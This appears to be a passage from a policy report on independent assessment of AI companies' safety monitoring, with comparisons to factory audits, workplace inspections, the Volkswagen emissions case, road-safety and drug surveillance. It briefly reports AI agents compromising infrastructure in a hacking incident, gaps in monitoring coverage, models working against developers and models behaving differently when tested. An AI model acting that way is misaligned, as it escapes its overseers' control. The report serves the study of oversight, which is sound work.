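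METR's investigation at OpenAI shows why assessors need time. The team had planned to stay for two days, working from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. METR noted gaps in its drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a broader set. To check this set, METR drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. It estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its conclusions would have rested on the transcripts OpenAI first selected.

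METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. METR was also concerned that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says this concern affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information, though METR could state whether important material was missing. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR couldn't disclose the redactions independently.

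That review found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, and it was already expanding the monitoring system during the review. The findings describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so they may reveal little about the current one.

### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too.

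Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators are to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled. It is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money.

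Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, set up under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. Accenture may well do honest work, but it could lose more than a consulting contract if its report is damning.

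OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it.
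- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run. A broader review of monitoring depends on a further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work and broader access in early 2027.
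- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also says the work supports its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

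Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

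OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally.

Those statements matter because the terms restrict what Apollo may publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff routinely ignore alerts, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. These are real protections, and the four questions Apollo is studying are specific enough to produce unwelcome answers. But an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without approval, so the critics are right that the published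 terms don't provide employee-like access.

A dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees has added to the distrust. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and thezvi writes that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. The three say OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", and Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Their accounts don't establish whether the dismissals were justified, but even justified dismissals could make other employees afraid to speak to assessors.

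Fear of creating evidence for lawsuits discourages companies from sharing logs, and it applies to assessors' reports too. Charnock and colleagues note that a US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court has yet to test these allegations.

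### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle before work begins, and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can reach, model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
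| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance; assessors control their reports and have no significant commercial ties to the developer |
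| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board |

They would eventually also bring in a government body for serious problems that the board fails to address. They want developers to grant requests for further information by default, give reasons for any refusal, and publish a plan for acting on the recommendations.

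Internal systems change quickly, which is an argument for keeping assessors in the company continuously. If flaws appear at a steady rate and every review finds them all, annual reviews leave a flaw undiscovered for six months on average, and quarterly reviews for six weeks. But assessors who spend years among the same colleagues may grow reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, or having off-site staff from the assessors' organisation review the findings.

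Developers worry that assessors will carry trade secrets to competitors. Company-owned devices, limits on taking notes off site, and a waiting period before joining a rival would each reduce that risk. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, an assessor could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

OpenAI's programme is a first step towards meeting these standards. Apollo's and Transluce's engagements have fixed lengths, and the four organisations together do not fully review what OpenAI's agents can reach. Amodei's promise of ongoing access comes closer to meeting them, but Accenture's business ties conflict with the recommendation on independence.

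The recommendations are based on a few short pilots and comparisons with industries such as nuclear power and banking. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to make incidents rarer. This is plausible, since assessors have already found flaws that companies then fixed. But there have been too few assessments to compare incident rates with and without them.

### From a working safeguard to less harm

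Embedded assessors can establish that a safety measure exists, that it runs, and that staff follow it. For monitoring software, they can read the code, test the live system, and check what staff did about past alerts.

An accurate figure for a safeguard's coverage can still mislead, because a small gap can contain a large share of the danger. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read its agents' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

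Repairing a safeguard may reduce harm only slightly, or not at all. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 seriously harmful actions a year. The software monitors 80% of their activity and flags 80% of the harmful actions it sees, and staff stop half of the flagged actions in time. That prevents 32 harmful actions and lets 68 through. If an assessor finds the gap in coverage and the company extends monitoring to all activity, staff stop 40 actions and 60 get through, about 12% fewer than before. If staff always respond too late, closing the gap prevents nothing. METR tested the coverage and accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring, but its report mentions no test of the response.

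To tell the effect of such a fix from that of a new model or new tasks, an assessor would have to collect:

- the date of every change to a safeguard, and which agents or users it applied to
- the number of tasks agents performed, by model, type of task and level of access
- attempted and completed harmful actions, counted under a fixed definition
- a random sample of unflagged activity
- the time between each alert and the response
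- losses reported by the people and organisations affected

If the detection software changes, the assessor should also run the new version on old transcripts to keep the counts comparable. An on-site assessor could also ask the company to roll out a safeguard to its teams in random order.

According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the set-up used for the public ChatGPT. If that set-up combines several safeguards, the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. Assessors could repeat the test in a sealed environment, removing one safeguard at a time. This would show how each safeguard changes the agents' behaviour, but not how much harm it prevents outside the test.

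These assessments also focus on what AI does inside the company or during training, whereas the victims in the bank example lose money because of what a customer does with a chatbot. If embedded assessors had access to customer conversations, they could search the logs for messages from fraud cases themselves instead of leaving that search to the developer.

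## Independent inspectors in other industries: do they report the truth and reduce harm?

Outside assessments of AI companies are too new to have much of a track record, but governments have sent auditors and inspectors into factories for decades. In a few cases, researchers have tested whether these inspectors and auditors report honestly and whether their visits prevent harm.

### Auditors paid by the polluter

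Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, much as Anthropic is to pay Accenture directly.

Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm that filed false reports could lose it. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

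Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement. They randomly divided a provisional list of plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, then removed those that turned out not to need an audit. That left 233 plants under a new system and 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

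- Assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Pay: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Checking: staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- Bonus, in the second year only: the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

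Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported dust in chimney gases above the legal limit at 7% of plants, but the rechecks found it at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. These patterns suggest that many auditors made up a figure that would pass.

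Across all pollutants, 56% of the rechecked readings under the old system met the limits, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system reduced these false reports of compliance by 23 points, or about 80%. It did not end them, since 39% of auditors' dust readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of rechecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new system. The improvement therefore can't have come only from hiring more honest firms.

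About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the small change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The estimate depends on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

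Better information reduced pollution mostly at plants far above the limits, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. These plants were the most likely to be punished. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but rarely did either when a plant was slightly over.

The experiment comes closer to measuring harm than most studies of auditing, but Duflo and colleagues measured emissions rather than illness. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, using estimates of pollution damage from elsewhere that may not fit Gujarat.

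### Which change made auditors honest?

Every plant under the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment supports the package as a whole. The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and did not jump under the old system. But at that point auditors also learned how the formula scored their first-year readings, and the researchers reassigned auditors to plants, so the bonus may not explain the whole jump.

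The checks probably helped too. Once the colleges began rechecking plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately at those plants if one of their clients had recently been rechecked.

Higher pay alone seems unlikely to have worked. Firms that earned the higher fee at some plants continued to misreport at others, so the extra income did not make them honest in general. Without checks, an auditor could keep the extra money and still file a false report. But higher pay may make auditors more careful if they can lose the contract for false reports. The Gujarat experiment did not show that the central fund or random assignment would work alone.

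### Do inspections prevent injuries?

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others. They matched each chosen firm with one in the same industry and region, and if several were suitable, they used the one with the most similar number of employees.

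Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs than the comparison group. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the reduction lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. The team found no significant effect on employment, sales or firm survival.

The study compared inspected firms with a matched group, so it was not quite a randomised trial, despite its title. According to a US Department of Labor review, the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn the firms, so they could not identify those that lost the lottery. The department rates the causal evidence as moderate. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

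Inspections can also change what firms report. Inspectors often find incomplete injury logs and order firms to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise while real ones fall. After the federal government fined a few large plants for bad records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. To avoid this problem, Levine and colleagues used claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, because inspections do not change the incentives to record those claims.

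An inspected firm might instead discourage its workers from filing claims. A sprained wrist is easier to hide than an amputation, so if firms were hiding injuries, small claims should fall much more than large ones. A Harvard press release reprinted by Capital & Main reports savings in both small and large claims. The total cost of claims also fell more than their number, so the average claim became about 18% cheaper. If firms had hidden only minor injuries, the average would have risen. A few expensive claims can change the total cost substantially, so this evidence is reassuring but not conclusive.

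### What larger studies found

Later studies examined Site-Specific Targeting, a programme in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces with high injury rates. The Californian team analysed the programme's random selection of workplaces in a project described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, and again in Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. The Labor Department commissioned its own trial, which Cave, Dieterle and colleagues (2017) describe in *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design*. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces above and below the injury rate at which an inspection became more likely.

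| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Ventures | Lottery, 13,251 workplaces | 3% fewer serious injuries among those chosen (p = 0.07) |
| Johnson and colleagues | Lottery | 9% fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years |
| Cave and colleagues | Random assignment, 2,520 workplaces | No significant effect |
| Cave and colleagues | Injury-rate cutoff, 7,045 workplaces | No significant effect |
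| Li and Singleton | Injury-rate cutoff | 1.6 fewer injury cases per 100 full-time workers |

The 3% is smaller than the 9% partly because it measures the effect of being chosen by the lottery rather than of being inspected. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces that the lottery chose, and within three years it had also inspected 24% of those not chosen. Dividing 3% by this 56-point difference gives an effect of about 5% per inspection. The remaining gap probably comes from the longer period and from how the researchers handled late inspections.

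The null results from Cave and colleagues are weaker evidence against inspections than they appear, because problems in running the trial left it with too little statistical power. In the final report on the same work, *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) caution that the results make only effects outside the confidence intervals unlikely. Together, the studies suggest that inspections modestly reduce injuries, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

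Inspecting one workplace may also make others safer. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) found that injury rates were 2.2% lower over four years at the inspected company's other sites. A study that includes such sites in its comparison group will underestimate the effect of an inspection.

Inspectors visit only some of the places they should. According to Workforce Bulletin's *OIG Recommends Changes to OSHA's Site Specific Targeting Program*, the Labor Department's inspector general found that OSHA did not inspect 84% of the workplaces on its annual target list. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most.

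Targeting mattered in Gujarat too. While the audit experiment was running, the pollution board sent extra inspectors to randomly chosen plants. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists report that these visits raised compliance only slightly and found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the board chose itself. Although random assignment is the best way to learn what inspections achieve, regulators may do better to choose where most inspectors go.

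### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years while polluting heavily on the road. The case shows what outsiders needed to catch this cheating, though a single case can't show how often they catch it.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know what European diesel cars sold in the United States emitted in normal driving. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), engineers at West Virginia University were first contacted about the project on 15 November 2012. They proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

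For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and up hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both as Volkswagens. The third car met the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

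Both Volkswagens passed the official test in the California regulator's laboratory. One emitted 0.016 grams per kilometre there but averaged 0.26, about 16 times as much, on a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

Hills and heavy traffic can raise emissions, so a gap between laboratory and road results does not prove fraud. But the engineers had checked the cars and found no faults, and the third car, also a diesel, met the limit in most ordinary driving. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three vehicles. The California regulator then pursued the matter. In later slides, Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university team, credits the regulator with having "carried the torch" and says serendipity played a major role.

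On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen of equipping cars since the 2009 model year with software that turned on the full emissions controls only when it detected the official test. The engineers had published their report 18 months after the first contact, and the authorities took another 16 months to make the accusation. By then the cars had been on sale for about seven years. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

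Volkswagen could not prevent the discovery, because anyone with a car and the right instruments can measure its exhaust. The law set a limit in the same units, and the official test was standardised, so the engineers could compare the same car's laboratory and road results. They did not need an insider or access to the software.

ICCT (2014) assembled road data on 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. By 2017, the West Virginia team had tested five Fiat Chrysler vehicles in the laboratory and on the road, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). The EU began requiring road tests for new car models that same year. ICCT (2020) still listed as an open question whether any cars contained undetected cheating software.

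### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives from Gujarat probably applies to AI, because an AI assessor who hopes for another contract also has a reason to please the client. Rechecking could be easier for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions may change in the ten days between two visits, but a second team can run the same tests on the same version of a model if the developer keeps it available.

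Rechecks work best when the first assessor has reported a number. In Gujarat, a dust reading could be compared with a second reading and with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If an AI assessor writes that a company's monitoring is "adequate", a second assessor can disagree but can't show that the first one lied. Assessors could instead report the share of agents' activity that the monitoring covers, or the share of planted violations that it catches. If regulators set minimums for these figures, they could also look for suspicious clusters of results that barely pass.

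A harder problem is that only a dozen or so companies develop the leading AI models, whereas researchers could randomise hundreds of factories. Even with many sites, detecting a 9.4% fall in injuries with the conventional 80% power requires about 3,200 injuries in total, nearly nine times the AI Incident Database's count of all incidents in 2025.

Regulators could run this kind of study on the businesses that use AI, because there are thousands of them. For example, a health regulator could choose by lottery which hospitals' chatbots to inspect. The regulator should keep the list of hospitals not chosen, which the Californian researchers lacked. It should also count injuries from a source that the inspection does not affect, such as compensation claims, rather than from the hospitals' own logs.

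Injury rates in voluntary schemes also need careful interpretation. OSHA gives special recognition to workplaces with good safety programmes, and their injury rates are far below the average for their industries. Levine points out that a low injury rate is also a condition of joining. If 100 average firms adopted a safety method that does nothing, some would have fewer injuries after two years by luck. Only those could join, so the members would seem to have improved. If AI companies with good records are the most willing to sign a voluntary accord or invite assessors, comparing their incidents with other companies' would be similarly misleading.

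The Volkswagen method is harder to apply to AI. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, much as the cars did, but the equivalent of a road test would mean observing users' private conversations. A developer can also change a model between two tests, a problem the engineers in West Virginia did not face because they could keep driving the same car.

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the dirtiest factories expected the state regulator to punish them. The outside assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable regulator to act on their reports, so if they find a serious weakness, they can't make the company fix it.

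## Long-running monitoring of harm in other fields

Some monitoring of harm has run for decades and covered whole countries or, in one case, the whole atmosphere. Four examples are the monitoring of American road safety, medicines, Britain's limits on paracetamol pack sizes, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### Road deaths and the lives that standards saved

In 1975 the US Department of Transportation began an annual census of deaths in motor vehicle crashes. According to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), a summary by an insurer-funded institute, the census records the type of crash, vehicle and road, and the characteristics of the drivers. Officials compile it largely from police reports, so carmakers cannot keep a death out of it. Road deaths are also hard to overlook. The chance of being reported in the incident formula therefore stays close to 100%, so analysts only have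 to separate the harm rate from exposure.

Mileage estimates help show whether road deaths fell because driving became safer or because people drove less. In *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimated that deaths fell from 39,254 in 2024 to 36,640 in 2025, and that deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.19 to 1.10. The rate fell by a slightly larger percentage than the count because people drove about 1% further. These figures don't show why driving became less deadly.

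To credit a particular safety measure, NHTSA works backwards from the deaths that still occur. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, describes the model. By 2014 the agency had evaluated nearly every life-saving technology that carmakers had introduced since about 1960. The model takes the deaths in vehicles with a technology and estimates how many people would have died without it. If the technology cuts the risk of death by a share e, then

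lives saved = deaths × e ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose seat belts cut the risk of dying in a crash by 45%, and 550 people die while wearing them. Without belts, 1,000 would have died, so the belts saved 450 lives.

NHTSA estimates that vehicle safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019, according to *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. The agency values the total benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) compare the two in a technical report.

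The totals depend heavily on e. If belts cut the risk by 30% rather than 45%, the same 550 deaths would imply 236 lives saved, about half as many. According to Jensen, NHTSA has conceded that no database holds enough information for an exact count. In its announcement, the agency also credits the standards with the whole benefit, although carmakers might have fitted some of the technologies without a legal requirement. The model estimates what would have happened without the equipment, which may differ from what would have happened without the law.

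### Did safer cars make drivers careless?

The lives-saved model also assumes that people drive the same way in a safer car. The economist Sam Peltzman challenged this assumption in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), arguing that drivers had responded to regulation by taking more risks. The same effect, called risk compensation, made the hospital chatbot's filter useless once nurses stopped checking.

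Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists offer a way to test the idea, because seat belts don't protect them. If belted drivers become reckless, these deaths should rise. Peltzman concluded that they had risen enough to offset the lives saved inside cars. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in occupants' deaths. Peltzman had inferred how people drove from national trends in deaths rather than observing drivers, and those trends also depend on income, alcohol, the age of drivers and much else.

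Later studies mostly contradicted him. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving in time-series data, but the effect appeared small compared with the direct protection from the safety devices.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had a better design. They used the different times at which American states adopted belt laws, together with data on how many people wore belts, to estimate the effect of belt use on deaths. Belts reduced total traffic deaths, and Cohen and Einav found no significant support for risk compensation. But the benefit was significantly smaller than the figure NHTSA used, which suggests that the agency's count of lives saved by belts may be too high.

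Other researchers reassessed the evidence, extending the data from 1997 to 2019. They linked primary belt laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, to 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths, according to FORRT's replication catalogue entry *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. This supports the laws, but data on occupant deaths cannot settle Peltzman's claim about people outside the vehicle.

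Drivers do compensate for safety measures in some settings. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. In NASCAR races, a compulsory head and neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but the number of accidents per race rose. For road safety as a whole, the evidence suggests that compensation reduces the benefit of safety measures but leaves most of it intact. Cohen and Einav's test came almost three decades after Peltzman's challenge, and it was possible because governments had kept counting deaths of people inside and outside cars.

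### Rival carmakers share their data

The census of deaths cannot easily show whether automatic braking works, because police record a car's identification number but often only the manufacturer knows which optional safety features the car was built with. In 2018 NHTSA and a group of carmakers therefore set up the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Carmakers send lists of equipment to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and MITRE matches them with police crash reports.

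The partnership published its first results four years later, in *Largest Government-Automaker Study Shows Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking*. Its second study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for the oldest models to 52% for the newest.

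PARTS didn't have the mileage of most cars, so it couldn't get such a figure by dividing crashes by miles driven. It instead used a control crash, a type of crash that depends on how much a car is driven but not on the safety feature. Automatic braking should stop a car from hitting the one in front but make little difference to whether someone hits it from behind, so the number of times cars are struck from behind can stand in for how much they are driven.

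PARTS later tested this shortcut in *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025). Nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, and the analysis used those from states with crash data.

| | With automatic braking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven, millions | 66,761 | 23,680 |
| Crashes into the vehicle ahead | 6,104 | 5,213 |
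| Times struck from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |

The equipped cars had 91 crashes per billion miles and the others had 220, a difference of 58%. The equipped cars ran into someone 0.24 times for each time they were struck (the control crash), compared with 0.50 for the others, a difference of 53%. After adjustments for the car's model year, the state and similar factors, the reduction was 50% by mileage and 48% by control crash.

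Crashes in which a car was struck from behind were an imperfect control, because equipped cars also had about 6% fewer of them per mile. The control-crash method therefore slightly understates the benefit, but for automatic braking its estimate is close enough to the mileage estimate to trust the method. For features that keep a car in its lane, the mileage estimate was too imprecise to be a useful check.

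Effects on injuries vary more, and judging driver assistance as a single product would hide the differences. In *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS found that automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, and those with serious or fatal injuries by 41.8%. The worst crashes often involve high speeds or drunk drivers, which the systems can't always handle. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced injury crashes with people outside the car by only 8.5%, and lane departure warnings had no significant effect unless the car also steered itself back.

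A separate study by General Motors and the University of Michigan linked automatic braking to 57% fewer injury crashes, according to CollisionWeek's *GM UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). That is close to the PARTS result, though General Motors also supplies data to PARTS.

PARTS records whether a car had a feature but not whether the driver had switched it off. It also has fewer and fewer cars without automatic braking to use for comparison. Among models from 2020 onwards, there are so few that the analysts had to add a correction to separate the effect of automatic braking from the effect of the car being newer. The latest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looks for conditions in which equipped cars make up an unusually large share of crashes, such as icy roads, curves and older drivers, instead of estimating effectiveness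 as before. Those patterns might reflect weaknesses in automatic braking or just differences in who buys cars that have it.

Competing carmakers take part in the partnership (PARTS) because of its rules. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the government pays for the program, each member has one vote, decisions need everyone's agreement, and any member may leave. The public sees only combined results, and each class of vehicle in the studies had to include models from at least three carmakers. PARTS is not an independent monitor, because these rules prevent outsiders from learning whose brakes work worst and let a single company block an awkward question. It has still produced better evidence about a safety measure's effect on harm than anything AI developers have published, using data that no carmaker could have interpreted alone.

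### Medicines and the missing denominator

Medicine regulators began by collecting reports of suspected side effects. Doctors and patients can send these to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and manufacturers must forward any they receive. The FDA can count the reports, but it can't tell from them how many people took the drug or how many side effects nobody reported. In a review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir (2006) found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

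Reports are most useful for injuries that have few other causes, such as the limb malformations that doctors linked to the sedative thalidomide around 1961. They work badly for common illnesses. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Similarly, a coroner investigating a suicide has little reason to suspect a chatbot.

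In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could search the health records of 100 million people. The result was Sentinel, which began as a pilot called Mini-Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to them. Each one runs the program on its own computers and returns mostly summary tables. Researchers have proposed similar remote queries for AI companies' logs, but in Sentinel the regulator chooses the questions. The records also include people who took a drug without problems, so the FDA can calculate how common a problem is among everyone in the records who took it.

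An early test concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. In 2011 the agency received 542 reports of deaths linked to dabigatran and 72 linked to warfarin, according to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit. Adjusting for the number of users would have made dabigatran look even worse, because far more people took warfarin. The comparison was misleading because deaths linked to dabigatran were more likely to be reported. Doctors seldom reported bleeding caused by warfarin because they had known about the risk for half a century, while a death on a new drug attracted attention.

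Mini-Sentinel compared new users of dabigatran and warfarin by counting hospital stays for bleeding in the gut or brain. In November 2012 the FDA announced that the rate was 1.8 to 2.6 times as high among warfarin users, depending on the analysis. The alarming reports were not evidence that dabigatran caused more bleeding overall. However, this first comparison did not adjust fully for differences in age and health between the two groups.

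A separate FDA study did so, using the records of more than 134,000 patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Graham, Reichman and colleagues (2015) matched patients on their medical histories. Those on dabigatran had 66% less bleeding in the brain and 14% fewer deaths, but 28% more major bleeding in the gut. The FDA could rule out the broad fear within about two years of approval, and confirmed the narrower risk of gut bleeding about eighteen months later. A large randomised trial had found much the same pattern before approval, which makes the result more credible.

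That research measured a drug's risk, but health records can also be used to measure the effect of a safety measure. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used an interrupted time series from 11 health plans and found that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 31% relative to the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22%. They detected no change in completed suicides. If untreated depression caused the rise in poisonings, the warning did harm. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor proxy for suicide attempts. The dataset was large but lacked a good measure of harm, so it left open whether the warning had helped or harmed young people.

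### Smaller packs of paracetamol

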